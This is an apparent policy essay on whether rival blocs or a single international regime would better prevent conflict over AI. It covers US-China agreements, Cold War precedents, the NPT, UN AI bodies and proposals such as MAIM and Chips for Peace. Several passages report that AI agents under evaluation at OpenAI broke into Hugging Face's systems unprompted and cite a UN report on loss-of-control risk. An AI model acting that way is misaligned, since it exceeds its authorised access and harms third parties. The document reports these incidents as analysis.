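The understanding on military AI is less firm than the agreement on the channel. Bessent described the understanding in two ways in the same interview. One version was about major military operations, while the other, as reported by The Straits Times, was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The wider version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the narrower one might not.

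No written statement released after the Shenzhen meeting contains either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. That is broader than Bessent's version but does not mention military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to more in private, but only one party has publicly described a military commitment. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments included it in their written accounts.

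"Involved" could mean that a person approves each strike, starts an operation that machines then carry out, or watches and can intervene. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

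Even a precise rule on human involvement might not prevent an accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If a system wrongly reported incoming missiles, an officer with two minutes to respond could approve a strike and still satisfy the rule. Liao added that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. Without them, it is hard to know which decisions a rule should cover.

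### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union built two successful arrangements for avoiding accidental conflict while they led hostile alliances. The hotline set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis used a pair of teletype circuits rather than a telephone, because leaders could study a written message and translate it accurately. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for encounters between the two navies.

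| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 | Military AI understanding, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Signed memorandum | Signed agreement | A line in each government's summit text | Oral, described by the American side |
| Users | Heads of government | Navies | Not announced | Not applicable |
| When it applies | "In time of emergency" | When ships or aircraft meet at sea | AI "incidents", undefined | "Major" operations or "any" decisions |
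| What it requires | A working link; no duty to use it | Specific conduct, signals and warnings | Setting up the channel | Human involvement, undefined |
| Regular review | No | Every year | Possibly through the AI dialogue | None announced |

The hotline was useful partly because it let leaders explain a military move before the other side misread it. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. American carriers launched aircraft, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship. As in the Australian case, the accident involved friendly countries, but a rival was watching and could have mistaken the response for an attack on Egypt.

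The two governments also agreed on when to send a warning, which the original hotline agreement had not specified. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They could define that event quite easily, because each government owned its nuclear weapons and usually knew where they were. An AI company, by contrast, may know about an accident long before its government does. If Washington learns of an intrusion three months after it happens, being able to message Beijing in seconds will not save much time.

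The Incidents at Sea Agreement is probably the better model for AI agents. In the late 1960s American and Soviet crews often flew low over each other's ships or cut across their paths, and sometimes they collided. The 1972 agreement required both sides to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and give advance warning of dangerous activities on the high seas. It also barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. By a commonly cited American count, incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1974. Relations were also improving, so the agreement may explain only part of the drop.

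The agreement did not ban surveillance, set a minimum distance between ships, or cover submerged submarines. It worked partly because neither navy had to give up much. A similar agreement on AI could require companies to label their agents' traffic so that a victim can identify the owner, forbid offensive tests against real systems in the other country, and set a deadline for reporting an accident. It would not need to settle who may buy chips or how to govern AI worldwide.

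Such rules would be harder to keep for AI than for naval encounters. Sailors could usually see which ship had come too close, whereas an attacker can disguise the source of a cyber intrusion. Navies also answered to the governments that signed the rules, while most advanced AI agents belong to companies. And governments that spy through computer networks may like being able to call an operation an accident. For the rules to hold, Washington and Beijing would both have to believe that they gain more from clear explanations than they lose in deniability.

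The naval rules also depended on people who knew each other. American and Soviet officers met for reviews almost every year, even after relations worsened in the early 1980s. China and the United States have a similar forum. Their militaries met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The two sides also held crisis-communication talks in Washington that month. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the September agreements mainly for setting up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

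A forum or a telephone line doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. The naval forum had existed for three years when the two planes collided in 2001, but American diplomats struggled for hours to reach a senior Chinese official. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has sometimes withheld contact to show displeasure, so an AI channel might be least available when relations are worst. The two governments could reduce this problem by making technical staff, rather than ministers, responsible for accident reports.

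Neither Cold War arrangement required a single regime, which suggests that rival blocs could manage many AI accidents by communicating directly. But both arrangements covered only two countries. If an American agent disrupted a port in Malaysia that Chinese ships use, a line between Washington and Beijing could help keep the two from blaming each other, but it would give Malaysia no right to a warning. A state in both groupings, such as Kazakhstan, would have to rely on whichever side chose to share information. The blocs could commit to warning any affected country, as governments did for nuclear accidents within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

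## Would a single regime be calmer?

A single AI regime would give governments one place to settle disputes about the rules, but those governments would also have to decide what to do when a member broke them. In the nuclear regime, two hostile military blocs negotiated the main treaty together, and it has lasted for more than half a century. Yet suspected breaches of nuclear and other weapons commitments came before the wars against Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025.

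### What centralisation would do to disputes

Cihon and colleagues list authority and efficiency as advantages of a central AI body, and slowness, brittleness, and the difficulty of combining many members with strict rules as disadvantages. They think forum shopping, in which states pick whichever institution suits them, could count for or against centralisation. They were writing about good governance rather than war, but each of these considerations also affects how often and how badly states quarrel.

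A body with authority can stop rules from contradicting each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged industry to switch to chemicals called HFCs, even though these are potent greenhouse gases. No institution had authority over both the ozone and the climate agreements, and governments didn't agree to phase HFCs down until 2016. In AI, one bloc might order companies to give foreign investigators their records after an accident while the other forbade it. A company that obeyed one government would break the other's law, and both governments would have a grievance. A central body might prevent such a clash. Cihon and colleagues report that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with the World Trade Organization (WTO). But they suspect that bodies like the WTO are powerful mainly because the United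 States backed them.

A single regime's efficiency probably matters less for conflict. Poorer countries can't send experts to dozens of separate meetings, so a single body would make it easier for them to take part and to complain about an accident, though a great power might not listen.

Forum shopping can prolong a dispute by letting each side find a sympathetic forum. In 2000 the European Union took a dispute with Chile over swordfish to the WTO, while Chile took it to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The two bodies could have issued conflicting rulings, but the parties reached a provisional deal in 2001 and suspended both cases. Having several forums can also give a frustrated government an alternative to retaliation. Forum shopping is riskier when one side is much stronger, since, according to Cihon and colleagues, the United States led most successful examples of moving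 an issue between institutions.

Large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, whereas the trade round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible". A long negotiation could also make rivalry worse for a while. A government that expects a limit on computing power in five years has a reason to build as many data centres as it can before then, and its rival may see this as a bid for dominance.

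A central body would also concentrate the damage if it failed. Suppose one institution handles incident reports, test standards, access to chips and military uses, and has a 20% chance of collapsing within ten years. If four separate bodies each face the same 20% chance and fail independently, there is a 59% chance that at least one collapses but only a 0.16% chance that all four do. The failures wouldn't be fully independent, because a crisis over Taiwan could disable all four at once. Even so, two governments with separate bodies could more easily keep reporting accidents if they stopped talking about chips.

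A regime usually has to loosen its rules to attract broad membership. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate kept its legal obligations weak so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, and the United States has since left twice. Weak AI rules would give members less to quarrel over but would also restrain them less. Strict rules might keep the United States or China out, and the regime would then be another bloc.

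### The case for several institutions

The Carnegie Endowment's paper argues that a regime complex, meaning a set of separate bodies, suits AI better than a single institution because the bodies can work on science, access and military uses at the same time. Governments can also invite different members for different problems, and can start with non-binding declarations where a treaty would take years. The paper acknowledges that governance of cyberspace fragmented badly because the major powers disagreed. To limit that danger, it recommends including rivals in some of the bodies, and it praises Britain for inviting China to the first AI Safety Summit in 2023.

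The main advantage of this arrangement for limiting conflict is that a dispute on one subject need not end cooperation on another. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached despite the dispute over data centres is some evidence for this. But governments can link subjects whenever they like. In July 2024 China suspended arms-control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, although the talks had a separate purpose and separate officials.

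More institutions don't necessarily mean more participants. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that despite hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important collaborations on AI. A regime complex could therefore leave most countries out of discussions about disputes that affect them.

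### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to put a dangerous technology under a single regime came less than a year after Hiroshima. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, from mining uranium to running reactors. Its inspectors would look for secret work in any country. Once these controls were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch also insisted that violators be punished swiftly and that no government be able to use its veto to escape punishment.

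The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the opposite sequence, in which governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before discussing controls. He would not give up the veto. Moscow had reason to be wary of Baruch's terms. Foreign inspectors would have entered a very secretive country, a UN majority friendly to Washington would have judged violations, and the Americans would have kept their bombs during the transition. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the vote achieved nothing, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

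More generous terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he probably wouldn't have stopped it in return for an American promise. Still, the plan would have required the weaker power to accept inspection and possible punishment while the stronger one kept its advantage. Any AI regime would face a similar problem in deciding which side accepts limits first.

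The positions are partly reversed today. In 1946 the leading power proposed the central authority and its rival refused. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. A country that expects to keep its lead has little reason to accept common rules, unless it fears accidents or its rival's progress more than it values that lead.

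### A treaty between two blocs

Washington and Moscow did agree on a nuclear regime twenty-two years after the Baruch Plan, while they led hostile alliances and supported opposite sides in Vietnam. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and every other member promised not to acquire any.

Alliance politics nearly prevented the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had been considering a nuclear-armed NATO fleet that would include West Germany, and the Soviet Union refused to sign anything that allowed it. After the Americans dropped the idea, the two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967, leaving the article on inspections blank because they hadn't agreed on it. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, which delayed American ratification,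 but the treaty still took effect in March 1970.

The NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union asked much more of other countries than of themselves. Neither had to give up a weapon or admit inspectors to its bomb factories, and neither wanted West Germany to have the bomb. The blocs also helped the regime, because American promises of protection made it easier for West Germany and Japan to do without nuclear weapons, and Moscow could make its own allies comply. The two sides shared this regime while remaining rivals over technology, which Western governments kept withholding from the Soviet bloc through CoCom, their export-control committee.

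The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty included both the United States and the Soviet Union, but China and France stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. It also didn't slow the superpowers' own competition much, since the number of Soviet warheads roughly quadrupled between 1968 and 1986.

An AI treaty modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) might keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and smaller states while placing few limits on the United States and China. The two countries could probably negotiate such a treaty more easily than one that limited their own companies. It would do less about disputes between them, and the countries that had most of the obligations would resent it, as many non-nuclear states resent the slow pace of disarmament under the NPT.

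### When a member breaks the rules

The NPT sets no penalty for cheating. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check nuclear material, and if the agency's board finds that a state has broken its inspection agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council. The Council may order sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force, but it doesn't have to, and any of its five permanent members can veto a proposal. A state can also leave the treaty on three months' notice. Governments that find this process too slow have sometimes acted alone.

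| Case | What the regime's institutions did | What states did on their own authority |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993–2006 | IAEA reported breaches; Security Council imposed sanctions after a nuclear test in October 2006 | United States considered bombing a reactor in 1994, then negotiated |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Security Council sent inspectors back and warned of "serious consequences" | United States, Britain and partners invaded |
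| Iran, from June 2025 | IAEA board found a breach on 12 June; UN sanctions returned in September | Israel attacked on 13 June and the United States on 22 June; both attacked again from February 2026 |

With North Korea, the prospect of collective action alone raised the danger. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. When the United States sought UN sanctions in June 1994, North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war. A visit by former US president Jimmy Carter helped bring about a deal that October. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the treaty in January 2003. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until after North Korea's first nuclear test, more than three years later. That caution may have helped to avoid a war, but it did not stop North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons.

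Iraq's obligations came mainly from the Security Council's ceasefire terms after the 1991 Gulf War, which covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In November 2002 the Council unanimously passed a resolution giving Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. The United States and Britain argued that this and earlier resolutions already authorised force. France, Russia and China disagreed, and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, later called the war illegal. In March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and investigators afterwards found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The inspections had produced evidence against the war, but the invaders used Iraq's long record of obstruction to argue for it publicly. The Bush administration had other reasons to remove Saddam Hussein and might well have invaded anyway.

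Imperfect inspection would be much more dangerous if punishment were automatic. Suppose a regime has 50 members, one of which is cheating. Its inspectors catch a cheater 90% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest member 4% of the time. An average round of inspections would produce about two false accusations (4% of 49) and 0.9 correct ones, so more than two-thirds of the accusations would be false. Inspectors of AI might do worse, because they would have to judge software that a company can copy or alter in minutes. A second inspection before any penalty would remove many errors but would also give a real cheater more time.

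The IAEA board's finding against Iran in 2025 did not call for an attack. Israel, which isn't a party to the NPT, had been preparing one for months, so the finding probably affected how Israel justified the attack more than whether it attacked. The strikes also weakened inspection, because Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

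The return of UN sanctions on Iran tested a way around the veto, the problem that had divided Baruch and Gromyko. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the sanctions would come back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block them alone. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. Russia and China called the move invalid and rejected the sanctions, so the major powers disagreed about whether sanctions that formally bound every UN member were in force.

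If every member had a duty to punish violators, a single violation in a regime of 100 members would oblige 99 governments to act, including many with no quarrel of their own. This might deter a small country, or persuade it to give way quickly. But if the violator were the United States or China, many members would have to start a trade dispute with one of their largest customers. Some would obey and others would look for an excuse, and the regime could split into the blocs it was supposed to replace.

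Members could instead limit both who retaliates and how much. In the WTO, only the injured country may retaliate, and arbitrators can set a ceiling. In 1999 the United States claimed that European rules on banana imports cost it $520 million a year, but arbitrators allowed it to retaliate for only $191 million. The dispute lasted for years without spreading far beyond trade. In AI, this approach would work better for losses that arbitrators can price, such as a broken contract for chips, than for a secret project that endangers everyone. It also depends on the consent of the strongest members. Since December 2019 the WTO has been unable to hear appeals because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

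### How far the United Nations has got

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025, but neither makes or enforces rules. One is a scientific panel, and the other is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, which the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes as the first global platform devoted to the subject.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States demanded a vote on the panel's 40 members and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with China and Russia, Newsday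 reported, so the vote was not split between the two AI blocs.

The experts on the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts the panel with the UN's climate panel, where governments review drafts and approve the summaries. That process gives governments a stake in the findings, but it takes six or seven years, whereas the AI panel reports annually. Developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in the AI panel, but richer countries opposed this. Four of the AI panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

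The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In September the panel assessed an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it warned that a local failure could spread across borders and that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

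Such an account, from experts whom both blocs' members helped to appoint, could make it harder for governments to give conflicting versions of an accident. But the panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research. It couldn't have compelled OpenAI to hand over records, and it would have no more power over a Chinese company. The Hugging Face case was also fairly easy politically, because an American company's agents had attacked another company rather than a foreign government.

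The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments therefore seem to want the Dialogue mainly for access to the technology and may have little interest in using it to manage disputes between the two largest AI powers.

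The Dialogue's first co-chairs concluded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Their successors, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks on "common understandings" before a UN review in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any later sessions.

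In November 2026, a committee approved a Russian draft resolution on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, a much closer vote than the one in February. The United States and the European Union had objected to the draft. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while CNews gives 42. Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea, and Western governments particularly disliked the passages on sharing technology. The narrow result is therefore better evidence of how states viewed this text and its sponsors than of how much they support the panel or the Dialogue. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

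Some governments want the UN to go further. On the day the panel published its assessment of the Hugging Face incident, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

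Even this framework might not become a single regime. Before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the aim was to make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model" (quoted by Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). That aim is closer to the Carnegie Endowment's regime complex than to the authority Baruch proposed.

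## What do proposals for rival blocs and for a single arrangement say about conflict?

The main proposals are meant to prevent a war over AI by very different means: military superiority, the threat of sabotage, access to trade, inspection, or common membership of the United Nations. All except those for a UN-centred system would involve denying advanced chips to somebody at some point. Even a single regime could therefore have outsiders with a grievance.

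The table compares six proposals on the same five questions. The proposals are ordered from arrangements that keep rivals apart, through clubs that countries can join later, to arrangements meant to include every major power from the start.

| Proposal | Who is in | What it controls | How members enforce it | What happens to outsiders | How its authors expect to avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
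| Coalition of democracies (2024–26) | Democracies first, then others that meet its standards | Chips, chipmaking machines, model safety | National laws and joint export controls | No chips, and growing pressure to join | Superior strength deters rivals until they accept a deal |
| Deterrence by sabotage (2025) | No membership; mainly the US and China | Any bid for AI dominance | Each state threatens to sabotage the other's projects | Both powers keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states | Nobody starts a project that a rival will wreck |
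| Certified jurisdictions (2023) | Any state whose laws pass an audit | Civilian AI | Import bans, and possibly chip export bans | Lost markets until they pass | Leaves military AI aside |
| Chips for Peace (2024) | The US and its allies first | Frontier AI and chips | National regulation and joint export controls | No chips unless they accept the rules | Outsiders can't race ahead, so members needn't cut corners |
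| Halt led by the US and China (2025) | Ideally every state | Large training runs, chip clusters, some research | Chip tracking and inspection, with force as a last resort | No chips, and possible action against dangerous projects | Neither rival builds what the other fears |
| UN-centred platform (2025) | All UN members | Standards, reporting, emergency response | Reviews, arbitration and reputation | Nobody is outside | Shared forums keep information and trust flowing |

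### A coalition strong enough to deter rivals

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips from adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with other countries in return for their support. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off taking the same bargain than fighting a stronger opponent.

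The fullest version is in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where Amodei added a section on mutual defence. Members would "defend each other with AI and from adversaries' AI", produce enough drones and cyberdefences between them, and share AI-driven intelligence. Existing AI agreements contain nothing like this. Amodei doesn't say whether a member would have to fight for another, so the promise could mean anything from shared software to a full defence pact. He also wants each nation to keep full authority over its own affairs, which suggests members could opt out.

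Amodei's coalition would start with democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but meet its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He would ideally like the whole world to join, so he intends the coalition to be more open than a bloc. But the Chinese government could probably qualify only by changing how it rules, and Chinese leaders may see an invitation on those terms as little different from a demand for a new political system.

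The coalition could provoke a war while it was still gaining its advantage. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Chinese leaders who believed this would expect to be defenceless within a few years and would have a reason to act before then. Benson and Smith see this danger in the period when an alliance is forming.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react to such an advantage. He agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates about what a lead in AI would bring. Manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter in a war. These objections partly conflict, because if a lead is worth little, China has little reason to strike pre-emptively. But China's leaders would act on what they believed, and could go to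 war over an advantage that wasn't real.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied to the 2024 essay that month in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so whoever won the race to build it would lose control of it. He proposed that the United States and China each stop their companies from building such systems, for the same reasons that governments regulate drugs or aircraft. Both could keep developing AI that people can control, and together they could press other countries to adopt similar rules.

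Much of the disagreement depends on what each side expects the other to do. If a government scores winning the race at 10, a rival's win at −5, a world where nobody builds the system at 0, and loss of control at −100, then once the rival has stopped, it gains by building alone only if it puts the chance of losing control below about 9%. Its expected score is 4.5 at a 5% chance and −1 at a 10% chance, so two governments that read the same evidence slightly differently could make opposite choices.

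If the rival is certain to build, however, a government with an even chance of winning does better by racing at any level of risk, unless its entry makes a disaster more likely. Several race models suggest that it would. Tegmark's proposal therefore works best if both governments share his view of the danger, or if each can check that the other has stopped.

### Slowing down while keeping the lead

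Amodei changed his mind about speed in September 2026 and, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access similar to an employee's, and check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination raises legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The steps need not happen in strict order, and Anthropic committed to the first.

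He did not give up the aim of staying ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits export controls with helping to defend the democracies' lead in computing power, and describes the present task as largely to avoid squandering it. (Anthropic would also benefit commercially from limits on its Chinese competitors.)

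The size of the lead limits how long the democracies can delay on their own. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. If the democracies were eight months ahead, they could delay by at most eight months before China caught up. Even a one-year delay would require another four months, which would have to come from an agreement with Beijing or from controls that held China back further. Tighter controls would probably make an agreement harder to reach.

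The US government may not want either kind of arrangement. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes slowing development because "whoever wins AI wins". According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks similarly believe that the first country to build something like human-level AI will use it to gain a strategic advantage.

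The proposal's language could also make negotiation with China harder. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, thinks China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats, though he admits that the study didn't test leaders. He would begin with what both sides stand to lose, as in the Cold War talks on limiting strategic weapons.

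This worry has only partial historical support. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, and in December 1987 he signed a treaty with it to eliminate a class of missiles. But by then the Soviet Union had a new leader and Reagan had softened his language.

### Peace through the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that neither great power would let the other achieve complete dominance through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

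A state that saw its rival bidding for dominance would begin by spying and covertly interfering with the training of the rival's AI model. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments that foresee this to hold back from such bids. They recommend that states make the sequence of responses clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection, to reduce the chance that a limited attack turns into a wider war.

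Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an obvious attack, but MAIM requires a government to attack first, in peacetime, to stop work whose purpose it may have misunderstood. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the nuclear comparison and see a risk that sabotage would escalate. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that spies could miss a real breakthrough or react to one that never happened.

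David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would have to set their red lines much earlier, because an attack just before a project succeeds could easily come too late. But earlier red lines would also cover more ordinary work, so governments would have more occasions to consider an attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

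Allies who are expected to join in retaliation would make sabotage less attractive in this standoff. As a rough illustration, suppose a rival would lose 40 units if the other side's project gave it dominance, sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping the project, and retaliation by the project's owner would inflict a loss of 4 units on the rival. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the rival puts the chance of dominance above about 17%. If the rival expects the owner's allies to add 3 units of retaliation, that threshold rises to about 29%.

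Between 17% and 29%, the allies prevent an attack. They also remove the threat that was supposed to stop the project, so the project can continue until it looks more dangerous. A rival that then attacks faces several states instead of one. The alliance therefore makes sabotage less likely but more likely to lead to a wide war, a trade-off also found in ordinary defence pacts.

The risk of attack also depends on where the data centre is. If an American company trained the model in Japan, an attack on the building would be an attack on Japanese territory. Washington and Tokyo already accept that even a cyberattack can trigger their defence treaty. The United Arab Emirates, where American companies have also planned large data centres, has no such treaty, so a rival choosing between the two sites would have a reason to attack the one in the Emirates. Spreading a project across a bloc could therefore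 shift the danger to the partners with the least protection.

Host governments could also restrain a bloc's leader. Japan could refuse to host a project that might provoke an attack, or insist on inspections that reassured China about the project's purpose. That would be easier if the leader needed Japanese land and electricity and couldn't build elsewhere.

### Clubs that outsiders can join

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new international organisation that would inspect governments instead of companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries.

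Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign regulators meet the safety standards of the UN's aviation organisation. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico fixed the problems and regained its rating in September 2023. The dispute probably stayed small partly because the penalty was narrow, the standard was public, and Mexico knew what it had to do. But the two countries are also close trading partners, and neither suspected the other of using air safety to prepare for war.

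Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal. Governments would accept audits of a civilian regulator more readily than audits of a weapons laboratory, so the exclusion makes the club more realistic. But the club would not cover the projects most likely to frighten a rival.

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposes a club whose members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits, and coordinating to stop non-members from undercutting these efforts. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The club's leverage would come from the United States and its allies' control over most of the important steps in making advanced chips.

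A country would qualify for O'Keefe's club by regulating AI, whereas Amodei's coalition also judges how a government treats its citizens. In principle, China should find the club easier to join. However, the founders already deny China the same chips for military reasons, and the US government has never said what China could do to regain access. Chinese leaders would need some assurance that compliance would restore it.

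### When a club grows and when it hardens

A country joins when it would lose more by staying out than by following the rules. For example, a club might have three founders and five outsiders, with every outsider losing 2 units from each member's import ban. By following the rules, the outsiders would lose 4, 7, 9, 11 and 30 units respectively. The one that would lose 30 is a rival power that would have to open secret projects to inspectors.

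When the club has three members, a country that stays out loses 6, so the country that would lose only 4 by joining joins. A country that stays out then loses 8, which is enough to bring in the next one, and this continues until the club has seven members and only the rival is outside. The rival stays out because it loses 14 by being excluded and would lose 30 by joining, even though its membership would do the most to prevent a war.

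The rival could also have stopped the growth at the beginning by giving the country with a cost of 4 another 3 units to stay out. That country would then no longer join, and no other country would find it worthwhile to go first. Small states that could start or block such a sequence should therefore expect offers from both sides, much as Kazakhstan has received.

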